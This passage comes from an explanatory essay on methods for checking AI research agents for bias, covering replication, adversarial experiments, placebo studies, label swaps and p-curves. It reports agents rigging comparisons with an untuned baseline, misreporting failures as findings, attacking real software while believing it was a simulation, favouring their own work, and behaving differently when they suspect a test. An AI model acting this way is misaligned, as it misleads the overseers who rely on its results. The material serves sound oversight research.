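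This limit is severe in the invented study. Using the agent's two trained models and their answers to the role-played scenarios, an overseer can run only six of the 36 paths, by changing the judge and the exclusion rule. All six show an improvement of 2.6 to 3.0 points, so the finding looks robust. Another 12 paths need answers to new questions. The remaining 18 need a retrained version of the old model, and only these reveal the unfair baseline. *Making Uncertainty Visible* warns that a multiverse can create an "impression of invulnerability and finality", and six matching results could easily have that effect here.

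Miao and colleagues suggest extending Agentic Bootstrap to the choice of data set, software, benchmark and metric, and mention evaluations of AI models as one use. They have not tested the extension, but it suits experiments on AI systems because a trained model can answer new questions in hours, whereas asking 1,000 people takes weeks. Retraining takes more compute, so the overseer could start by running the six combinations of test set and tuning with one judge and one exclusion rule, which would be enough to reveal the effect of the baseline.

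Benchmarks are harder to treat as interchangeable than exclusion rules are. If the new method reduces deception in role play but not in factual answers, the difference may be real, and an average over both would hide it. The overseer should treat the choice of test set as Type U and report the results for each set separately. A set of benchmarks can also be biased as a whole. If every available test uses short conversations in English, adding more of them gives no evidence about long tasks or other languages.

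A wide set of benchmarks cannot replace a missing control group. Suppose the new method involves 10% more training than the old one. The extra training alone might reduce deception, and testing this requires a third model given the same amount of extra training on unrelated material. Existing answers also cannot show whether the new model becomes more deceptive when it believes nobody is checking, if the agent never tested that situation. Someone has to notice that these data are missing and collect them.

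## Repeating the study with new data and independent analysts

New data can show whether a result came from luck in the original sample. That luck affects every reanalysis of the same data, but it probably won't recur in a new sample. A repeat can also vary what the first study held fixed, for example by tuning the old method that was left untuned in the invented study of deceptive answers.

Researchers who repeat published studies often fail to get the same results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes how a project called SCORE repeated studies from 164 papers. The repeats had a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, but for only about 49% of the papers did they give a significant result in the original direction. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Some decline was likely because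 the project repeated only positive results. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of success, so an overseer should choose a definition before the repeat begins.

### Three ways to repeat a study

| Repeat | In the invented study | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The same plan on held-back data | Put new role-played scenarios to the same two models, with the same judge and decision rule | A result that came from luck or from searching the original data |
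| The same question with a fresh design | Ask a team that has not seen the plan to choose its own scenarios, judge and settings, and to train both models again | A result that depends on one team's choices |
| An experiment built to make the claim fail | Tune the old method as well as possible, then compare | A rival explanation, such as unequal tuning |

To repeat a study on held-back data, the overseer sets some data aside before the agent starts, as CONFIRM's replication gate requires. These data lose their value if the agent can keep checking its results against them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The agents never saw the correct test answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score. Their best method closed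 97% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels, compared with 23% for the best method the researchers had tuned by hand. Limiting submissions prevented cheating only with a very strict limit of around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks. One worked on both mathematics and coding, the other only on mathematics. When they adapted one of the top methods to a production model, the gain was within the margin of error. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* therefore urges others to test agents' ideas on held-out data. In a later project by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, however, the strongest methods their agents found for reducing failures such as deception also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

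### How much one repeat proves

A repeat with 80% power has an 80% chance of success if the effect is real and as large as expected. If there is no effect, a two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold still gives a false success in the predicted direction 2.5% of the time.

| Outcome | Chance if the effect is real | Chance if there is no effect | What the outcome favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 80% | 2.5% | A real effect, by 32 to 1 |
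| Failure | 20% | 97.5% | No effect, by about 5 to 1 |

The overseer multiplies each ratio by the odds before the repeat, then converts the result to a probability. If one in five training methods of this kind works, the starting odds are 4 to 1 against. A successful repeat changes them to 8 to 1 in favour, or a probability of 89%. A failed repeat changes them to about 20 to 1 against, or 5%.

A failed repeat is weaker evidence than a successful one, and a small sample weakens it further. In the invented study, 1,000 questions per model give 59% power, so a failure favours no effect by only 2.4 to 1. The SCORE results suggest that original estimates are also often too high. If the true improvement is 1.5 points instead of 3, the 1,600 questions that should give 80% power give only about 27%, and a failure favours no effect by 1.3 to 1. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer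 biology* also cautions that one failed repeat does not settle whether a finding is credible.

### Why a biased design succeeds again

The 32 to 1 ratio compares a real effect with chance and does not account for bias. Suppose the overseer repeats the invented study with 1,600 new scenarios but keeps the old method at its published settings. The likely result is about 192 deceptive answers under the old method and 144 under the new one, with a p-value of 0.006. The evidence looks stronger than before, but the comparison is just as unfair. If the overseer tunes the old method first, the likely result is 152 against 144, with a p-value of about 0.63.

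This has happened in research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a language model's weights during training. Many papers reported that a new optimizer trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that several of these papers, written by different researchers about different methods, had taken their AdamW settings from the same published recipe. The recipe gave them all a weak baseline, since changing only its learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model.

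Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and for the largest models tested (1.2 billion parameters), the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) recommends comparable tuning budgets for this reason, and notes that giving a new optimizer AdamW's settings can be unfair to the new optimizer.

Studies with new designs can also reach different conclusions. Another group that compared optimizers at about the same time ranked some of them differently. Wen, Hall and colleagues think this was largely because the other group processed less data at each training step. Such a disagreement is useful because it identifies a condition that researchers can test next.

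### The case for adversarial experiments

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that agents make such tests more necessary. An agent that writes software can eliminate faulty versions by running each one against a set of tests. An agent that analyses a fixed data set has no equivalent check. It can change the exclusions, adjustments and statistical model, but each change may only produce another plausible account of the same data. To eliminate some of these accounts, someone has to run an experiment for which the accounts predict different results.

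Fa and Culjak therefore want scientists to treat agents' findings as hypotheses until experiments confirm them. When only observational data exist, they want every claim to come with the best available attempt to refute it. Researchers used to skip such attempts because they took too long, but an agent can now run them with almost no effort.

Their demonstration is weaker than their argument because the prompts specified much of each analysis. They gave two agents the same American health survey and asked one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. The first agent had to use the survey's weights and adjust for income, education, smoking and other factors, while the second had to ignore the weights and adjust for little beyond age and sex. For each extra 10 units of vitamin D, the first agent found depression scores 0.045 points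 lower on a 27-point scale (p = 0.0006), and the second found them 0.005 points higher (p = 0.855).

The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's 95% confidence interval (−0.050 to 0.060) includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. Miao and colleagues' experiment, which gave the same instructions to agents with opposing beliefs, is much better evidence that agents can reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

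The multiverse analyses of the fertility and hurricane studies weakened both claims without new data, by showing all the results together. Fa and Culjak also go too far, then, in suggesting that more analysis typically just adds plausible stories.

Access to experiments does not solve the problem either. Fa and Culjak expect the problem to fade once agents control automated laboratories, and some agents already run experiments. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a group of agents that carried out a calibration study on physical equipment and could reject one another's work. But the agent in the invented study also controlled its own experiments, and used that control to retrain the old method at worse settings. Someone with no stake in the claim should therefore choose the experiment that tests it.

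### POPPER's sequence of tests

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that tests a broad claim through a series of narrower ones. One agent proposes a test after seeing only the names and descriptions of the available data. A separate model rejects tests that are not relevant enough to the claim. A second agent then runs the test and obtains a p-value.

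POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that works like the payout on a bet. If the claim is false, a stake of $1 returns no more than $1 on average, even if the bettor uses past results to choose the next bet. The chance of ever turning $1 into $10 is then at most one in ten. POPPER multiplies the e-values together and accepts the claim if the total reaches 10, which should keep false positives at or below 10% even though it can stop at any time. The conversion formula is

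e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

When κ = 0.5, this equals 0.5/√p. Huang and colleagues give the example of a claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune-system protein.

| Test | p-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between the relevant proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Correlated gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
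| Common variants that affect the gene's activity | No result | – |
| Rare variants linked to immune traits | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the data so that no claim was true. Across three sets of claims, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of these false claims and 58% to 64% of the true ones. On one set, it performed about as well as nine biologists and bioinformaticians and worked almost ten times as fast, though nine people are too few to rule out a moderate difference in performance. Without the relevance check, false positives rose to 30% or more on the two sets of claims about genes. The system also needs a capable model, since a smaller one, Claude Haiku 3.5, accepted 78% of the false claims in one set.

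This is good evidence that POPPER controls false positives caused by chance, but shuffling also removes any bias in the data. If the invented study ran three times with the untuned baseline and gave a p-value of 0.03 each time, the three e-values of 2.89 would multiply to 24, and POPPER's rule would accept the claim. POPPER is also designed to refute the hypothesis of no effect, not the claim. With κ = 0.5, even the worst result for the claim only halves the product. And as Fa and Culjak note, POPPER has so far worked only with existing databases, so the overseer would still have to design the experiment with a tuned baseline.

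### Whether the second analyst is independent

Two successful repeats on separate samples favour a real effect over chance by 32 × 32, or 1,024 to 1, but they do not protect against a bias they share. Copies of one agent tend to make similar choices. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Codex used linear regression in almost every run, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that their nine agents soon concentrated on a few approaches unless each started in a different direction. An overseer can similarly assign different designs to different replicators. Even replicators built on different companies' models may share a weak baseline, as the optimizer researchers did.

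Replicators can also bias a study towards failure. *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien, 2019) examines a dispute over whether asking people about "being a voter" instead of "voting" raises turnout. Bryan and colleagues had found that it did, in experiments held just before two prominent elections. Another team found no effect in a much larger study, but ran it before mostly uncompetitive primaries. The team repeated the study with more prominent elections and again reported no effect.

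The second attempt included people who took part on election day, up to the close of polls, and some of them had probably already voted. Its statistical models also used 120 control variables, many of them closely related. Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the data with 270 models they considered reasonable, and 137 gave a significant effect. In shuffled data, 137 or more were significant only 3.1% of the time. When they added 930 models that reflected the other team's choices, 42% of the full set gave a significant effect. The other team's set of control variables gave far lower estimates than any alternative set.

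The dispute shows how much freedom a replicator has, but it does not prove that the original finding was right. Bryan and colleagues were defending their own work and acknowledge that they were not impartial. They also used one-sided tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. Their simplest comparison had a one-sided p-value of 0.036, which would be 0.072 in a two-sided test. The journal has since published a correction, which anyone relying on the exact figures should check.

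Preregistration may not solve this problem, because a replicator can register a design that is unlikely to detect a real effect. In the invented study, a sceptical agent could register a repeat with 200 questions per model. Even if it followed this plan exactly, it would miss a real three-point improvement about 84% of the time. The overseer should therefore review the repeat's design as carefully as the original's.

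### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design an experiment together and agree beforehand which result would support which side. Each side has a reason to object to a design that favours the other. Latham, Erez and Locke used this method in 1988 to settle a dispute about whether people perform better when they help set their own goals.

Researchers have tried versions of this with agents, mainly to choose between psychological theories. In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026) assigned agents to three theories of how people sort objects into categories. The agents proposed experiments on which the theories disagreed, and a computer simulated the answers using one of the theories. The system always identified the right theory when the answers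 contained no noise. For one of the three theories, it failed once more than 10% of the answers were random, possibly because the software that turned theories into testable models favoured the other two.

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) used human participants. Its agents designed experiments to distinguish between two theories of how people choose between products with several ratings, then revised the theory that did worse. In one series, the agents proposed that an extra point matters more when a rating is low than when it is high. The researchers preregistered three predictions and tested them on new participants. Two held clearly. The third effect was in the predicted direction, but its confidence interval included zero.

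These systems show that agents can design experiments to distinguish between rival theories. Neither experiment tested whether an opposing agent would notice an unfair baseline. Jagadish and colleagues ran every role on the same model by default, so the opposing agents may have overlooked the same problems.

For the invented study, the company could assign each training method to a separate agent, with the two agents built on different companies' models. Each agent would get the same computing budget and try to make its method as good as possible. Both would agree on the judge, the treatment of refusals and the decision rule. The overseer would then draw new scenarios that neither agent had seen. The agent responsible for the old method would have no reason to leave it at its published settings. This arrangement is untested and would fail if both agents secretly preferred the same outcome.

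### What a repeat costs

Studies of small AI models are the cheapest to repeat. Each training run in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' project took less than two hours, and the whole project cost about $18,000. At two hours per run, trying 40 settings for the old method would take 80 machine-hours, or one night on ten machines. A company that can afford this has little reason to accept an important result without a fresh comparison. Training a leading model from scratch costs far more, so the company may have to test the new method on smaller models. The method's advantage may be larger there than at full scale, as it was for the new optimizers.

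The overseer should set the number of repeats beforehand and count every one, because ten repeats of a study of a useless method have about a 22% chance of producing at least one false success.

Research on people takes longer. Jagadish and colleagues recruited 25 new participants online for each experiment, but larger projects need many more people and years of work. The New York Times (2026) reports that SCORE began in 2019 and grew to include 865 researchers. Agents could do part of this work. In *ReplicatorBench*, Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026) gave agents 39 social science claims that human teams had already tried to replicate. When given the new data, the best agent, running on GPT-5, reached the same verdict as the human team for 30 of them. When agents had to find the data online, GPT-5 found everything it needed in only 3 of 19 cases. Newer models may search better, but searching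 can't help if nobody has collected the data.

Recruiting and following patients for a clinical trial can take years, and a second trial may be hard to justify once a treatment appears to work. Most scrutiny therefore has to come before the first trial starts. The organisers can also ask a second team for a blind analysis, although both teams would still depend on the same patients, doses and measurements.

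## Testing an agent for bias across many studies

Repeating a study tests one claim, but a company that uses the same agent for dozens of studies also needs to know whether the agent leans towards one kind of answer. This is easier to test with an agent than with a person, because a scientist given the same problem 40 times would soon notice the repetition. An agent can start each run with no memory of the last, so the overseer can change one detail of a task and count how often the conclusion changes with it.

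### How a small tilt adds up

Suppose an agent's choices add 0.7 percentage points to the apparent benefit of any new training method. With 1,000 questions per model and about 10% of answers deceptive, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.3 points. If the method does nothing, one study has about an 8% chance of a significant result, which is hard to distinguish from the 5% expected without bias. But the average of 40 such studies has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the same 0.7-point bias would give a p-value of about 0.001.

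Averaging works only if every study measures the same thing. For studies on different topics, the overseer can count significant results instead. If there is no true effect and the analysis is valid, each study has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the favoured direction, so 40 studies should produce about one such result.

| Significant results in the favoured direction, out of 40 | Chance of at least this many |
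|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 1.7% |
| 6 | 0.05% |

Six or more favourable false alarms would occur by chance about 5 times in 10,000. An overseer might decide beforehand to investigate any agent that reaches four. If an agent's rate of favourable false alarms were 10% instead of 2.5%, this rule would catch it only 58% of the time. With 100 studies and a threshold of seven, the rule would catch it 88% of the time.

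These figures assume fresh data for every study. If 40 runs analyse the same data set, one chance pattern in it could produce 40 favourable results.

### Studies with nothing to find

To count false alarms, the overseer needs tasks with no effect to find. It can create them by shuffling real data, as Miao and colleagues did with the immigration figures. For an experiment on AI training, the overseer can use a placebo, such as a "new method" that only puts the same training examples in a different random order.

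The agent should train and tune both models itself. In the invented study of deceptive answers, the agent left the old model untuned. An agent given two finished models could not do this, so the test would miss the problem.

Suppose the agent treats the placebo as it treated the real method. The old method gives deceptive answers 12% of the time at its published settings. The placebo gives them 9.5% of the time, which the old method would match after a thorough search. About 44% of these studies, or 17 or 18 out of 40, would show a significant advantage for the placebo. This test would easily catch the unfair baseline, which passed a hash check, a count of tests and a repeat with new questions.

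The placebo runs also provide a better standard for judging the original result. About 36% of the placebo studies would show an improvement at least as large as the 3 points the agent first reported, so a useless method would often appear to do as well as the real one.

The wording of the request matters. Gunsilius and colleagues asked their agents for a compelling finding, and the agents often reported effects in pure noise. The overseer should use the company's normal instructions, and can add a second set of runs with wording that pushes harder for a finding to see how much difference it makes.

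False alarms in both directions suggest a different fault. If 6 of 40 placebo studies favour the new method and another 6 favour the old one, the agent may be searching for any significant result, or its standard errors may be too small. In an experiment by the economist Scott Cunningham, 15 AI agents analysed the same Brazilian data with the same estimator. Their estimates had a standard deviation of 0.442, but the average standard error they reported was 0.185, according to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a guide to Cunningham's newsletter. An agent that ignores this extra variation between analyses will be overconfident in its results, whichever direction they favour.

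A placebo cannot show whether an agent hides unwelcome effects. To test this, the overseer can give the agent an intervention known to be harmful, such as a training method that makes deception worse, and check whether the agent reports the harm less often when the user hopes for good news. An agent may also read the training code and see that a placebo only reorders the data. Reporting this would be good behavior, but the run would no longer measure bias.

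### Swapping the labels

An agent's preference for one of two real methods may reflect the evidence rather than bias. To check, the overseer can run the agent many times on the same two methods, P and Q, calling P the new method in half the runs and the old method in the rest. The table shows what a biased agent might do in 40 runs.

| | P labelled new | P labelled old |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tunes P more thoroughly than Q | 17 of 20 runs | 3 of 20 runs |
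| Agent concludes that P is better | 14 of 20 runs | 5 of 20 runs |

The methods are the same in both columns, so their quality cannot explain the change in conclusions. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for this change. The first row shows how the label affects the result. Recording design choices as well as conclusions makes the test more sensitive, because an agent may bias its tuning in almost every run but reach a different conclusion in only some of them.

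This swap does not identify the cause. The agent may have learned from published papers to tune whatever is new, or it may have assumed that the company wants the new method to win. Changing one label at a time can distinguish between these explanations.

| What the overseer changes | What it means if the conclusion follows |
|---|---|
| Which method is called new | A habit of favouring new methods |
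| Which method the user hopes will win | Deference to the user |
| Which method comes from the agent's own developer | Favouritism towards the developer |
| Which method the instructions mention first | A habit that depends on position |

The overseer should fix the number of swaps and the significance threshold in advance. Testing 20 labels at the 0.05 level will produce about one false positive on average, even if the agent is neutral.

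Cunningham gave 300 Claude agents data on the minimum wage to test whether suggesting an answer would affect their analysis. Some prompts steered the agents towards finding job losses, others towards finding no effect, and others were placebos. Personal Learnings reports that agents steered towards losses switched to another type of regression, extended the period to include federal increases in the minimum wage, and replaced a yes-or-no measure of an increase with its size. These changes made the estimates more negative, partly by changing the estimand. An overseer who compared only the final numbers might therefore conclude that the agents had correctly answered different questions. Because the experimenter assigned the prompts, the comparison shows that the suggestion influenced which question the agents answered.

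### When a model judges its own work

Labels can also affect how a model judges research, which matters when an AI reviews a design or audits a report. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work and found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A company that asks an agent to choose between the agent's design and a person's should therefore expect the agent to choose its own too often.

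A model can prefer its own work without recognising it, because it has the same blind spots when it reviews as when it writes. Removing the names from a paper would not correct this kind of self-preference.

An agent may give its own papers high marks because they are better or because it favours its own work, and comparing its marks with other reviewers' can show which. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each review the papers that all three had written, along with the code. Suppose that in a similar setup, agent A gives its own papers an average of 7 and agent B's papers a 6, while B gives A's papers a 6 and its own a 7. If A's papers were better, B should have marked them higher too. Instead, each agent favours its own papers by one point.

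The overseer can then attribute the same paper to different models. If the marks rise when the paper carries the name of the reviewer's developer, the name has an effect. If the marks stay the same but each reviewer still favours its own papers, shared habits are the likelier explanation. Hong's finding concerns a model's own output and does not show that models favour everything their developer makes. Self-preference also does not always change a ranking. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both had ranked the groups of agents in the same order, although GPT-6 Astra had judged some of its own work.

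### What past p-values can reveal

An overseer can also look for bias in the agent's completed studies by plotting a p-curve, which shows how the significant p-values are distributed between 0 and 0.05. If there are no real effects and no p-hacking, the p-values spread evenly. Real effects produce many very small p-values.

| Range of p | Share of significant results, no effect | Share of significant results, real effect and 80% power |
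|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 20% | 74% |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | 60% | 23% |
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 20% | 3% |

A z-curve converts the p-values to z-statistics and uses the significant ones to estimate the studies' average power, which is the share of all studies that should have been significant. If the estimate is 50% but 95% of the agent's reports are significant, many null results are probably missing, and the overseer can search the logs for them. A third approach is to look for bunching, an excess of p-values just below 0.05, as the caliper test does.

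Whether p-values bunch just below the threshold depends on how an analyst searches. Dropping a few refusals may move a p-value from 0.08 to 0.06, and another small change may move it to 0.04, where the analyst stops. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, calls this slow p-hacking. In fast p-hacking, the analyst switches between nearly unrelated tests. When there is no effect, the p-values of two independent tests differ by 0.33 on average, so the p-value can jump from 0.72 to 0.001 without landing near the threshold.

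In Data Colada's simulations, slow and fast p-hacking both raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%, but only slow p-hacking caused bunching. Seven independent tries would be enough to reach that rate, so an agent that switches test sets until one gives a good result can pass a check for bunching. Its p-curve may still look suspicious, because the significant p-values from fast p-hacking are spread evenly when there are no real effects. But if most of the agent's other studies concern real effects, their small p-values will hide this pattern.

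None of these methods can detect an unfair baseline, which can produce very small p-values just as a genuine improvement would. A faulty measure can do the same. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with too low a token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. The agent presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A failure this common could look like strong evidence in a collection of p-values.

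A suspicious pattern may also come from how the studies were selected. If a company keeps only the reports it likes, even an unbiased agent will seem to find too many effects. In *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues found bunching in human researchers' initial journal submissions, so peer review cannot be the only cause. The researchers may have p-hacked or submitted only their significant results. With an agent, the overseer can remove this uncertainty by including every study the agent started.

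### The 651 papers of the APE project

The Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project at the University of Zurich has produced a large collection of this kind. Its agents write complete economics papers on the effects of public policies without human guidance. In *Claude Code 35* (2026), Cunningham collected all 651 papers and used an OpenAI model to record their research designs, estimators, estimands, figures and tables. Cunningham mainly wanted to learn the agents' assumptions about how people expect such findings to be presented, though the title also includes the question of whether the agents p-hack.

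Cunningham published a claim about p-hacking in 651 papers but retracted it because the pattern came from rounding. The papers therefore provide no reliable evidence that results bunched near the significance threshold, and the retraction does not show that the agents were unbiased.

Rounding can create false bunching in z-statistics. Suppose a paper's table gives an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01. Dividing the estimate by the standard error gives a z-statistic of 2, just above the significance threshold of 1.96. But the unrounded estimate could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, and the standard error anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so the true z-statistic could be anywhere between 1 and 5. If many tables contain such numbers, a false peak appears where an overseer would look for p-hacking. The overseer can avoid this by taking unrounded results from the agent's output files.

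Even with exact numbers, an overseer could answer only part of the question from these papers. No journal had selected them, so journal selection cannot explain any bunching. But the agents may have chosen topics or data that made a clear result likely. One paper can also contain many related tests, which the overseer should not count as independent.

The collection shows a strong preference for difference-in-differences. *AI One-Shot Papers* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) found that 64.2% of 592 APE papers used this method or the closely related event study, while only about 35% of comparable working papers by human economists mention difference-in-differences. The method is easy to run but requires careful judgement about which groups to compare. A single paper that uses it is no cause for concern, and the preference is visible only across hundreds of papers. These counts don't show whether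 the preference favours particular conclusions, but placebo data could help test that.

### When an agent suspects a test

Placebos and label swaps are informative only if the agent behaves during a test as it does in real studies. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure does not show whether the model acted on the possibility, but AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

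Anthropic's measurements suggest that a model's suspicion of being tested can affect its decisions. The company's investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity and scored how far awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such a link in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, these figures do not measure whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

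An agent's behavior may depend more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it suspects it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, so a test can make an agent look worse than it is. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or a false one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.

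A small experiment on cheating seems to conflict with this result. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that offered an obvious shortcut. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's use of the shortcut fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. But the line described a benchmark that measures "agent behaviour", so it hinted at the objective as well as revealing that the task was a test. The two results are therefore compatible, though peralice describes the work as very tentative.

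An agent is less likely to recognize a label swap as a test than a placebo. If it finds no effect anywhere, it may guess that the task is a test for false positives. In a label swap, the agent sees only one version of an ordinary comparison in each run, and the bias appears only when the overseer compares the runs. The overseer should still avoid obvious cues, such as a prompt that emphasizes how much the user wants one side to win.

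Reading the agent's reasoning will not always reveal its suspicions. According to AISI, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra also solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

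A failed test therefore deserves more weight than a passed one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The paper recommends treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes the situation is simulated. Likewise, an agent that leaves only the disfavoured method untuned has shown a bias, whatever it believed about the task, while one that tunes both methods equally may have done so because it expected someone to check.

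### Hiding tests in ordinary work

The overseer can make tests harder to recognise by mixing them with the agent's normal assignments. A placebo study would arrive through the same system as a real one, with the same style of request, the same files and the same deadline. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly lists simulated deployment and monitoring of internal use alongside fixed tests.

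Label swaps are the easiest to hide, because both versions are real tasks. In the invented study, the company could commission the comparison twice, using fresh copies of the agent and reversing which method it describes as new. Each run would still produce information about the methods, so the main drawback would be the extra computing. If the company did this for every important comparison, it would have 40 pairs of runs after 40 studies, without writing any artificial tasks.

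Embedding also makes the tests more representative. A short artificial problem may not involve the choices that cause trouble in a long project, such as when to stop or which baseline to retrain. Agents may also be more biased on topics with a large one-sided literature than on invented ones.

Hidden placebos are harder to make convincing. If the overseer shuffles immigration figures among countries, an agent that knows the real figures may notice the change. Leaving the data intact avoids this, but then the overseer cannot be sure that there is no effect. The company must also keep placebo results out of its real decisions, so someone has to keep a list of the placebos where the agent cannot read it.

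An agent that suspects all its work is a test may behave well everywhere. The company would benefit, but it could not assume that the good behaviour would continue if the agent became confident that a task was real. To estimate this risk, the overseer can add a line about testing to a random half of the hidden placebos. If the agent raises false alarms in 6 of 40 placebos without the line and 1 of 40 with it, the lower rate is a poor guide to its ordinary work. If the rates are the same, suspicion may not affect the agent, or it may have recognised the tests in both halves.
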